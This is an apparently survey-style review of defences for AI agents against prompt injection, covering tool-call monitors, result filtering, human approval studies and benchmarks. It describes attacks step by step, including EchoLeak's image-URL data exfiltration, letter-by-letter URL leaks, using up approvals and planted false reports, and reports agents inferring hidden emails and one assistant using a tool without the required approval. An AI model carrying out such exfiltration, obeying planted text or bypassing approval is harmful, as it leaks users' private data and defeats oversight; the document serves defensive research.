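| Private data inferred from permitted results | An agent works out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual format | No tool returned the address |
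| An effect that nobody listed as a tool | An agent's answer contains an image, and loading the image sends private data to an attacker | No tool call takes place |

Code can block an unlisted effect once a developer knows about it, and it can make some inferences harder. It can do much less about false statements.

### What passed the strictest monitor

When Aljumaily and colleagues tested real models, 14 attacks got past the strictest monitor, 2 on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. All 14 occurred in the same task, in which the agent writes a report on pressure. The planted text was an instruction to describe the pressure as normal. The agent had permission to write the report, so the monitor allowed it.

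If each model's 156 attack episodes were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, each task had 12. The larger model would then have written the false report every time, while the smaller one wrote it twice. The policy limited which attacks could succeed, but how often they succeeded depended on the model. The true number of false reports may be higher, because the scoring program counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase.

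In the simulation, a fully compromised model caused harm in 23.1% of episodes, with an average severity of 0.69 out of 10. Both results would follow if the attacker could falsify a file in three of the 13 tasks and do nothing in the other ten. Three of 13 is 23.1%, and because writing a file scores 3, the average severity would be (3 × 3 + 10 × 0) / 13 = 0.69. A phishing email would score 5, so the harm probably came only from false files.

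The low average depends on the researchers' choice to score harm by the tool used, not by what the agent wrote with it. A false pressure report therefore scores the same as a false but harmless file. If the three false files had scored 9, as an unauthorised change to a machine's settings does, the average would have been 2.08.

More argument rules would not stop these attacks. A rule can check the file's location and format, but to reject a false report, the code would need the correct information to compare it with. Code can supply a single number by copying the sensor reading into the report, but the model would still write the words around it. In one logged attack, the report contained the attacker's false phrase next to figures that contradicted it, so a check on the figures would have passed the report.

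Supporters of model judgement have a stronger case here, because something has to assess the content. When Aljumaily and colleagues added marked text and a detector to the strictest monitor, no attacks succeeded on either real model. But the smaller model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 71% to 44%, and the attacks were fixed in advance. In the simulation, the same addition cut the success rate of a single attempt from 3.9% to 0.3%, but it made no difference against a fully compromised model.

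Tracking where data came from doesn't solve the problem either. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL, a system that does this, explicitly does not aim to stop attacks whose only result is misleading text. They expect this gap to grow as people act on more text written by agents.

### Filtering what tools return

An agent cannot copy a secret into an email if it never received the secret. Most monitors check only the outgoing call, but *Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement* (OBPE) also filters the result before the model receives it. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda published the design in August 2026.

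Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise one project's open problems in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent's credential gives access to many projects. OBPE handles the call in this order:

1. The platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to the call, so the agent cannot choose which policy applies to it.
2. A *connector* translates the call into terms the policy can use, such as the action, the type of record and the fields.
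3. A *gate* permits the call, denies it or holds it for a decision from outside.
4. If the gate permits the call, OBPE narrows the request. For example, it can restrict a search to one project, limit the number of records or remove a field that the agent may not change.
5. Jira carries out the narrowed request. The credential stays out of the agent's reach.
6. OBPE removes forbidden records from the result, then removes or masks forbidden fields. It also searches the remaining text for patterns that look like secrets, such as passwords, and masks them.
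7. The model receives what is left.

Two policies determine these limits. The data owner's policy limits what any agent may do or receive, and a second policy for a particular agent can only narrow those limits. Suppose the owner releases the title, status and assignee of up to 500 records, and a developer's policy for one agent lists the title, status and comments of up to 100 records. The agent receives only titles and statuses, for at most 100 records, because the owner never released the comments and the developer's policy doesn't list the assignee.

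Millstone and colleagues prove that *E*, the set of exchanges allowed under both policies, is a subset of *O*, the set the owner's policy allows. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that every call passes through OBPE and that the connector exposes every field the policy may need to control. It does not rule out harmful exchanges if the owner's policy allows too much.

The tests of OBPE used 71 tasks with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a program for managing IT support. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each of the 17 combinations of model and defence ran every task three times, for 3,621 trials in total.

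The main comparison covers some of these trials. In one group, the prompt gave the agent six rules for handling data, and the other group had the same prompt plus OBPE. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent made a forbidden change.

| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
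| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change made | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Task completed safely and usefully | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The last two rows move in opposite directions because they count different things. An agent could fulfil a task by making a forbidden change or by reading data it should not have received. A trial counted as safe and useful only if the agent fulfilled the task, avoided every failure and did not paraphrase any protected fact. Nearly all fulfilled tasks met that standard with OBPE, but most did not with prompt rules alone.

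The policy also required OBPE to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for approval, and the agents fulfilled none of these 12. These tasks make up 17% of the total, so they could explain most of the 18-point fall in fulfilled tasks. The test is weak evidence of how often OBPE would block ordinary work, because the policy left only five tasks completely unchanged.

Some tasks were variants of the same scenario. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and raised safe and useful completion by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). Code measured the failures, while language models judged whether a task was fulfilled and whether an answer revealed a protected fact. With a second judge, the gain in safe and useful completion was similar, at 19.1 points.

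Filtering within records prevented many more failures. With Claude Sonnet, controls on calls and whole records prevented failures in 46.7% of trials. This rose to 69.4% when OBPE also removed fields, to 88.6% when it also masked other fields and guarded updates, and to 100% when it also searched the remaining text for secrets. The search can still miss secrets in unexpected formats.

In a separate comparison, a second model reviewed the agent's answers but did not control its tools. Failures occurred in 58.6% of those trials because the review came only after the agent had received protected data or made a change.

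Claude Opus 4.7 also played an attacker in 20 tasks and could rephrase its request for up to 15 turns. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone and in 2 of 227 with OBPE. The attacker did not know OBPE's policy, so this test was easier to pass than one with an adaptive attacker.

### Hidden values that the agent worked out

In 1,065 trials with the full version of OBPE, four answers contained an exact email address that the agent had never received. The agents had inferred the address by combining a visible name with the company's usual address format. Some agents gave the address while explaining why they would not disclose it. Two of these answers account for the 0.2% in the main comparison.

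OBPE worked correctly in these cases, because nothing it returned contained the address. To stop the agent from guessing the address, the owner would also have to hide the names or the format, which the agent may need for its work.

In another trial, the agent learned about the contents of a hidden field from the number of matching records. It searched for email addresses containing certain text. OBPE removed the addresses from the results, but Jira or ServiceNow still searched them and reported how many records matched. The agent found two matches for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh". An agent that continued with shorter pieces of text could recover much of an address without receiving it. Millstone and colleagues compare this with a weakness in statistical databases that researchers described in 1979.

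Fixed checks can reduce this leak by rounding the counts, withholding results for very small groups or limiting the number of related searches. They could also block the agent from searching hidden fields, but they would have to distinguish its searches from the policy's own, since a policy may need a hidden field to select which records a team can read. Millstone and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

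### EchoLeak and the image nobody listed

A monitor on tool calls cannot check an effect that happens without one. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers at the firm Aim Security discovered in January 2025:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions, written to look like an ordinary business request. Microsoft's injection detector missed them.
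2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data.
4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything.

Two fixed checks should have stopped this. One removed outside links from answers but missed links written in an alternative format. The other allowed images only from approved sites. The attacker got around this check by using an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so the request appeared to go to Microsoft.

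Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and knew of no attack on a customer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Similar flaws have appeared since. In May 2026, the security firm PromptArmor reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The email could contain an image that sent data to an attacker when the user opened the message. That data could include links for downloading the user's files. A list of approved recipients would not have stopped the leak, because the email went to the user.

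These cases violate Anderson's condition that the monitor must always be invoked. Unlike a false report, they can be prevented technically, by checking every outgoing request, including those that software makes while displaying an answer.

### How Safe Url checks an address

OpenAI's Safe Url does this for web addresses. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a list of trusted sites is not enough, because a trusted site may forward a request to another site, as the Teams service did. A short list also produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

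Safe Url therefore checks the whole address instead of the site. If an address was already public before the conversation and independently of it, it is unlikely to contain the user's private data. The check works like this:

1. A *crawler*, a program that visits public web pages, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load a page or image automatically, software compares the exact address with this index.
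3. If the address is in the index, the agent can load it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user the address with a warning that it may contain information from the conversation.

Suppose planted text tells ChatGPT to add the user's login code to the end of an address on the attacker's site. The crawler has almost certainly never found that address, so the agent cannot load it silently. The block works even if the software doesn't recognise the login code or the attack. OpenAI uses the same mechanism in its Atlas browser and its Deep Research feature.

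An attacker can still extract information through an agent's choice of which permitted addresses to open. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes this attack on ChatGPT under an earlier OpenAI rule that let it open addresses only exactly as given. The attacker supplied a separate address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening the matching addresses in order.

According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an attacker can still extract data through URLs if the attacker's addresses are in the index, as OpenAI acknowledges. The owner of a large website may already have enough indexed addresses. With *N* of them, each visit can reveal up to log₂ *N* bits. A six-digit login code takes six visits with ten addresses, or two visits with 1,000. The blog suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address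 twice in a session. An attacker could get around this by using several addresses for each character, but would need more indexed addresses.

Anthropic had a related problem with Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Willison (2026) reports that the tool could open addresses from the user, from search results, and from links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude to spell out a user's name, home city and employer by following links one letter at a time. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages, which blocked the attack but also some ordinary browsing.

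Safe Url also protects only the parts of a product that use it. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of the check. OpenAI claims only that the check guards against data leaking unnoticed through a web address. The check does not make a page's content trustworthy or stop planted text from distorting an answer.

In June 2026, OpenAI began offering an optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing requests more tightly but disables some features. Willison welcomed it because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

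### Whether the remaining harm is small

Supporters of fixed checks can reply, often correctly, that permitted actions do less damage than blocked ones and are easier to reverse. If the bill-paying assistant overpays the electricity company, the user can ask for a refund. Someone can use a saved copy to correct a file that contains false information. An attacker who could empty the bank account would do far more harm.

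Permitted actions can leak data, and nobody can reverse a leak. In EchoLeak, Copilot only answered a question, which looks like one of the safest things an assistant can do, yet the attacker could receive confidential files. A low severity score for permitted actions is therefore reassuring only if the developer has found all their effects.

People also have to notice the harm before they can reverse it. The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee would at most have seen a broken image. A false pressure report may go unnoticed until someone checks the gauge. If an operator relies on the report and leaves a machine running, correcting the report afterwards will not repair any damage to the machine.

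If an agent emails a phishing link to an approved address, the monitor records only that an email went to an approved address. The recipient has good reason to trust the email because it comes from a real colleague's account. If the recipient enters a password on the fake page, the attacker can log in directly, and the limits on the agent don't restrict what the attacker does.

A developer has to rate the severity of a permitted action by the harm its content could cause, as well as by the tool it uses. Aljumaily and colleagues advise operators who consider false content more serious to require human review at a lower severity.

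## Whether human approval closes the gap

When code cannot decide whether an action is right, developers usually have the software ask a person to approve it. Somebody who has looked at the gauge can reject a false pressure report, and the owner of the bill-paying assistant may recognise the electricity company's account number. The protection depends on what the person is approving and how carefully they check it.

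### What the user approves

| The user approves | In the bill example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The assistant may use send_money | Have the assistant pay any account |
| One exact call | The assistant may pay $120 to this account number | Get a wrong number into the request and hope that the user misses it |
| A plan | The assistant may read the bill and pay the account named in it | Alter the bill |
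| A piece of data | The assistant may treat bill-december.txt as trusted | Alter the bill, or add instructions to it |

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and tries out five commercial agents. Some of the proposed systems let the user allow a tool always, once or never. Choosing "always" amounts to adding the tool to an allow-list. Four of the five commercial agents relied at least partly on frequent requests to the user.

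Approval settings did not always make clear who was deciding. In the Claude chatbot, a user can set a tool to "Needs approval", but Michael and Roesner found that Claude sometimes used such a tool without asking. For example, it created an email draft, and the browser's log listed the call as not requiring approval.

Approving a plan takes fewer decisions than approving each action. *AC4A* (2026) describes software that works out which permissions an agent's plan needs and lets the user edit them before they take effect. If the agent plans before it reads anything from outside, as CaMeL does, an attacker can change only the values in the plan.

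### How an attacker can use up an approval

Dongol compares approving a tool with approving an exact call. In both of his examples, Alice's agent reads an email, takes the reply that Alice approves and sends it. The agent's memory also contains private data that the plan never sends. If Alice's approval covers only the tool, an attack can go like this:

1. The agent reads an email from the attacker with an instruction to send the private data.
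2. Alice approves her reply, and the monitor notes that the agent may send one message.
3. Before the plan sends the reply, the model obeys the email and calls the sending tool with the private data. The monitor allows the call, which uses up the approval.
4. The plan tries to send Alice's reply, and the monitor refuses.

The attacker gets the data, and Alice's reply never goes out. In the second example, the approval covers the exact arguments of the call. The monitor blocks the injected message because it differs from the approved reply, and lets the reply through.

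A small leak remains if the private data is identical to the approved reply. The injected call then passes, and the message leaves one step earlier than planned. An attacker who can time the agent's steps therefore learns whether the data and the reply match, while one who can observe only the content and order of messages learns nothing extra. Dongol proves this for every injected instruction to send a message, provided the model does not keep obeying such instructions forever.

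The proof assumes Alice's approval is trustworthy. It guarantees that the agent sends what she approved, but not that she approved the right thing. If the bill-paying assistant asks to pay $120 to the attacker's account and the user agrees, the monitor will execute that payment.

### How many dangerous requests people catch

Anthropic ran the largest test of this and published it in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's model judge.

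The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the judge caught 89%. Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Judge allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The judge missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of them. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, so human approval added almost nothing to the judge in this test.

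Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The judge's rate stayed the same. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the two figures for testers come from different people, not from the same people as they tired.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the study to support making auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, because it wasn't theirs, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people might be even worse at catching a payment that differs from the right one only in its account number.

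Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most individual commands are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they have spotted a danger. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice an attack in one.

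Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to rate the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People do better in some settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. The prompts were in plain language, the session was short, and the unrequested actions were mild. One was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this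 group approved, perhaps because they were happy to have it done.

Seeing fewer prompts did not clearly make people more careful in Yan's study. In a second group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and left ten actions for the participants to review, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the group with 18 prompts. A third group, which wrote its own rules in advance, blocked about 40%. They set most of the rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. A drop from 18 prompts to ten may be too small to matter, since the decline in Anthropic's study appeared after 50.

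People also rarely notice unprompted that something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when an attacker had compromised the agent they were working with.

### What the prompt shows

Some approval requests look harmless even to a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient all look right, and the user would need to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

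Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
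| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the last version, the statement for report.csv is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from the statement was 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without the statement.

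Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert, whereas real users might go weeks without an attack. The statement also has to be correct. In a separate test, the monitor that would supply it detected 89.2% of violations, and a person who relies on the statement would probably approve most of the violations the monitor missed.

A useful approval prompt for the bill-paying assistant would show the amount, the account number, and the fact that this number came from an email and differs from the one in the bill. Code can supply these details if it has tracked where the account number came from.

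### Asking less often

The same tracking can reduce the number of approval requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* compares an agent that asks before every action with side effects with agents that ask only when a check on data labels fails. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, total requests in completed tasks fell from 48 to 32 with simple labels and to 19 with FIDES, while task completion stayed about the same. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack, so they measured the reviewer's workload but did not test how accurately a person would judge the requests.

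The agent Prudentia can ask the user to trust a piece of data instead of approving each call that uses it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once rather than approve ten calls, but the agent then trusts everything in the email. If an attacker has added an eleventh job and the user overlooks it, the agent can carry it out without asking again, whereas ten separate approvals would not have covered it.

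When there are fewer approval requests, the user also sees the dangerous one sooner. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a shell that tracks data in a similar way. In its tests, the user had received an average of 1.2 requests by the time a refusal blocked the attack, compared with 3.5 and 4.1 in two ordinary sandboxes.

### Repeated requests in a simulation

An attacker who controls the model can have it ask again after a refusal. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this with an invented reviewer, and no people took part. The reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

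*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*

where *L* is the average number of requests per harmless task and *k* is the number of earlier attempts and requests. A reviewer with no other work starts at 90%. With 0.6 requests per harmless task, the chance starts at 74% and falls to 36% after ten earlier requests.

With this reviewer and no monitor, the compromised model always managed to take a severe action, such as changing a machine's settings. A reviewer who always had a 90% chance of catching a harmful request would still have a 93% chance of missing at least one of 25, so tiredness was not the main reason for these failures. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore added a cap, after which software refuses all further requests in the session.

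| Requests allowed per session, with no monitor | Severe action by a compromised model | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100% | 99.5% |

With the strictest monitor, asking a person to approve severe actions made no difference, because the monitor had already blocked all the harmful ones. Review helped when the reviewer also had to approve less severe actions, such as writing a file, in tainted sessions. This cut the compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. Capping requests at one reduced the remaining harm from 0.24 to 0.04 on the ten-point scale.

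These results depend on a reviewer who starts out far better than the testers in Anthropic's study. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of harmful requests, the attacker's success rate would fall from 23.1% to about 20%, even if the attacker could ask for approval just once. Most attacks that get past the strictest monitor are also false reports, which a reviewer can catch only by knowing the correct figures.

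### A rule for using approval

The evidence supports asking for approval rarely, showing the exact effect of the call, limiting each approval to that one call, and capping the number of requests, though it is stronger for some of these measures than for others.

| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Ask rarely | Measured, with mixed results: people missed more after 50 prompts in Anthropic's study, but Yan found no benefit from cutting 18 prompts to about ten |
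| Show the exact effect | Measured on a small group by Hossain and colleagues |
| Tie approval to one exact call | Proved by Dongol, assuming that the user approves the right call |
| Cap the number of requests | Simulated by Aljumaily and colleagues with an assumed reviewer |

With the cap in place, an attacker can use up the allowed requests and prevent the agent from asking about legitimate work. The simulation does not count this as harm.

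The bill-paying assistant could follow this advice by paying familiar accounts without asking, within the spending limit, and asking only when an account is new. It would tell the user where the account number came from, and approval would cover only that payment. If the electricity company appears to have changed banks, the user still has to confirm the new number another way, such as by phoning the company.

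## What the checks cost in finished work, and how far the tests can be trusted

Most of the completion rates so far come from AgentDojo, whose tasks suit defences that decide early what an agent may do. In the bill-paying task, a model can tell from the user's request alone that the agent will need read_file and then send_money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan during the task. Li, Wen and colleagues did not build ToolFence, and every task in their own benchmark requires replanning.

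| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Attack cases | 629 | 560 |
| Tasks that need replanning | 6 | 60 |
| Average tools available per task | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Average steps per task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Average applications per task | 1.4 | 3.2 |

AgentDyn's tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub, and everyday errands. In each task, the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. For example, the bank holds any payment above $500 until the customer enters a code it has just emailed. A web page offers a discount to customers who fill in a form, and GitHub rejects a change until the agent has fetched the latest version of the code.

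### Completion rates on AgentDyn

Li, Wen and colleagues tested ten defences with the "important message" attack from AgentDojo. The table gives results for four of them on an older model, GPT-4o, and a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. DRIFT makes a plan at the start but has a model decide whether the agent may depart from it. The task completion figures come from runs without an attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attack success | Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Sonnet 4.5: attack success |
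|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because the agent finished none of its tasks. The other low attack rates may also make the defences look better than they are, since an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the planted text.

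With Sonnet 4.5, Progent cut successful attacks from five to one out of 560, but finished tasks fell from 43 to 10 out of 60. Few developers would accept that trade unless the five attacks were very damaging. Progent did best with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from 2026, but the agent still completed only 28.3% of the tasks, compared with 71.7% without a defence.

Suppose the electricity bill in the running example were $620. The assistant reads the bill and calls send_money, and the bank replies that it has emailed a verification code. The assistant now has to open the mailbox, find the code and enter it. The defences fail at this point for different reasons:

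- The tool filter chose its list from the user's request, which mentions only a bill in a file. It left out read_email because the task did not seem to need it.
- CaMeL's planning model wrote the whole program before the bank replied, and the program has no line for fetching a code.
- Progent can add read_email during the task, but a model has to decide which of some 33 tools to permit after each step. Li, Wen and colleagues found that its mistakes add up over a long task until the policy blocks almost every useful tool.

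Detectors that scan incoming text also kept the agent from finishing useful work, as fixed checks on tool calls did, when the text contained helpful instructions. The bank's message tells the agent to do something the user never mentioned, as an injected instruction does. GPT-4o completed none of the tasks with the Protect AI detector and 10% with PIGuard.

MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist planted instructions, had the best balance between finished work and security. It completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. This supports relying more on models' judgement, but the attack was a fixed text. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to MetaSecAlign, 96% of them succeeded. The ordinary Llama model completed only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks, so the training must also have improved something other than security.

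#### How far these results apply

Every task in AgentDyn needs replanning, which is probably as unrepresentative of real work as AgentDojo's 6%. If half of a user's requests resembled AgentDojo's tasks and half resembled AgentDyn's, GPT-4o would complete roughly 60% of them without a defence and 39% with the tool filter. This estimate uses the AgentDojo rates that Shavit calculated.

Li, Wen and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, because they had often stopped to ask in early runs. In everyday use, the assistant could ask the user for permission to open the mailbox and then carry on. This would recover some of the lost work, but the user would get more approval requests.

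Li and colleagues designed ToolFence for such cases. It lets a second model grant a missing permission during the task, and they give a login with an emailed code as an example. They tested it on four benchmarks but not on AgentDyn, so their results don't show whether these grants would solve the problem.

Zhao and colleagues report that a different kind of policy interfered much less with ordinary work. Their rules restrict a few dangerous actions, such as reading wallet credentials or running risky shell commands, and leave most other calls alone, rather than listing what each task may need. In 123 ordinary tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex made 899 tool calls. The monitor blocked one and sent eight to a person for review, so it interrupted at most nine of the tasks.

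Such rules rarely stop an agent from changing its plan, because steps like opening a mailbox to fetch a code don't break them. But they only protect against dangers somebody has thought of. Zhao and colleagues also note that their custom rules did not cover many of the tools in these tasks, and that the interruption rate may rise where there is more to protect. They counted interruptions rather than finished tasks.

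### Running time and model calls

The fixed check takes almost no time. In Shavit's system, ordinary code checked a call in a median of 5.7 millionths of a second. The delay comes from the models that write and revise the rules. GPT-5.2 took a median of 3.6 seconds to write the rules for a task, and about as long to review each blocked or flagged call.

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with CaMeL on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max as the agent:

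| Defence | Average time per case | Compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 s | 1× |
| ToolFence | 10.3 s | 1.63× |
| CaMeL | 81.7 s | 12.95× |

ToolFence consults a model only about permissions, while CaMeL had to generate code repeatedly. ToolFence's developers made the measurements, and a model better at writing CaMeL's programs might need fewer attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite a smaller increase from CaMeL's own paper, about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. That figure is based on tokens and 12.95 on seconds, so they aren't directly comparable, but 12.95 should not be taken as a fixed property of CaMeL.

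Leaving every decision to a model judge can take longer still than ToolFence. On the Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, Li and colleagues compared the full system with a judge that reviewed each call:

| | Model reviews per task | Running time | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | 0.9 | 1.8× | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| A judge for every call | 2.8 | 3.6× | 7.0% | 42.0% |

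The differences in security and completion are small, but the judge doubled the running time. ToolFence gains part of its advantage by reusing permissions it granted in earlier sessions. Without this reuse, it needed 1.8 reviews per task and took 2.4 times as long as the baseline.

Progent uses more compute because it calls a model after every tool call to decide whether to change the policy. When Narisetty and colleagues ran it on a small open-weight model, each task took about 15 times as many model calls as it did without a defence.

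Writing one policy per task costs much less. In *Only What You've Signed Up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models write policies for all 97 AgentDojo tasks. Each policy took 5 to 9 seconds on average, and the price ranged from about 0.8 cents with Gemini 3.7 Flash to 4 cents with Claude Opus 5. That price is negligible for a bank transfer, but a user who only wanted to know when a meeting starts would notice the delay.

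### Progent against an attacker who knew about it

A developer may accept these costs if the protection is real, but most tests of fixed checks have used attacks chosen in advance.

Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent would do better. They targeted the model that writes Progent's policy, because it can permit new tools after reading outside text. Their injected instruction described the attacker's action as a harmless step the user had already authorised. If this worked, the policy model would add the permission that action needed.

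Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, was both the agent and the policy writer. The test used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, and the researchers ran everything three times.

| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
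| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, but task completion under the standard attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. On average, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The researchers wrote a single adaptive attack text by hand and did not refine it after failures. To succeed, the text had to persuade the policy model to grant permission and the agent to act. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that presenting the action as harmless helped with the policy model but made the agent less likely to obey. A better attacker would look for wording that persuades both.

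The samples are also small. With eight user tasks and five attack goals, the Slack test had 40 cases per run, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% amounts to fewer than three cases per run. The workspace results can't be used to judge whether Progent stops attacks, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. Repeating the test three times shows that the results are reproducible with this model and attack, but results for others could differ.

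The Progent paper had reported similar results with GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues reported that their own attacks on the policy model succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. Neither team ran an automated search for better attacks.

### An automated search for attacks

Cardei and colleagues did run such a search. Their defence, CoDA, works with *diffusion language models*, which draft a whole passage and refine it over several steps instead of writing one word after another. At each step, software removes any choice that would break the policy, so the model cannot finish writing a forbidden tool call. A monitor checks finished calls instead, but the policies are similar in both cases. They list the permitted tools and can restrict arguments such as the recipient to values from trusted sources.

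For each pairing of a user task with an attack goal, the attacker could try up to 100 different texts:

1. The attacker starts with some known injection texts and runs the complete defended agent on each.
2. A language model reads the record of each run and explains why the attack fell short.
3. The search keeps the three most promising texts and uses the explanations to write new versions.
4. It repeats this until an attack succeeds or it reaches a set limit.

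The search made a great difference against an undefended agent running on DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind:

| Environment | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attacks | Cases broken by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Workspace | 0.2% | 28.6% |
| Travel | 0% | 74.1% |
| Banking | 7.5% | 77.8% |

The second column is higher partly because a case counts as broken if even one of many attempts succeeds. The comparison is still useful because a real attacker can also try more than once. Testing only the fixed attacks would have made the travel agent look safe.

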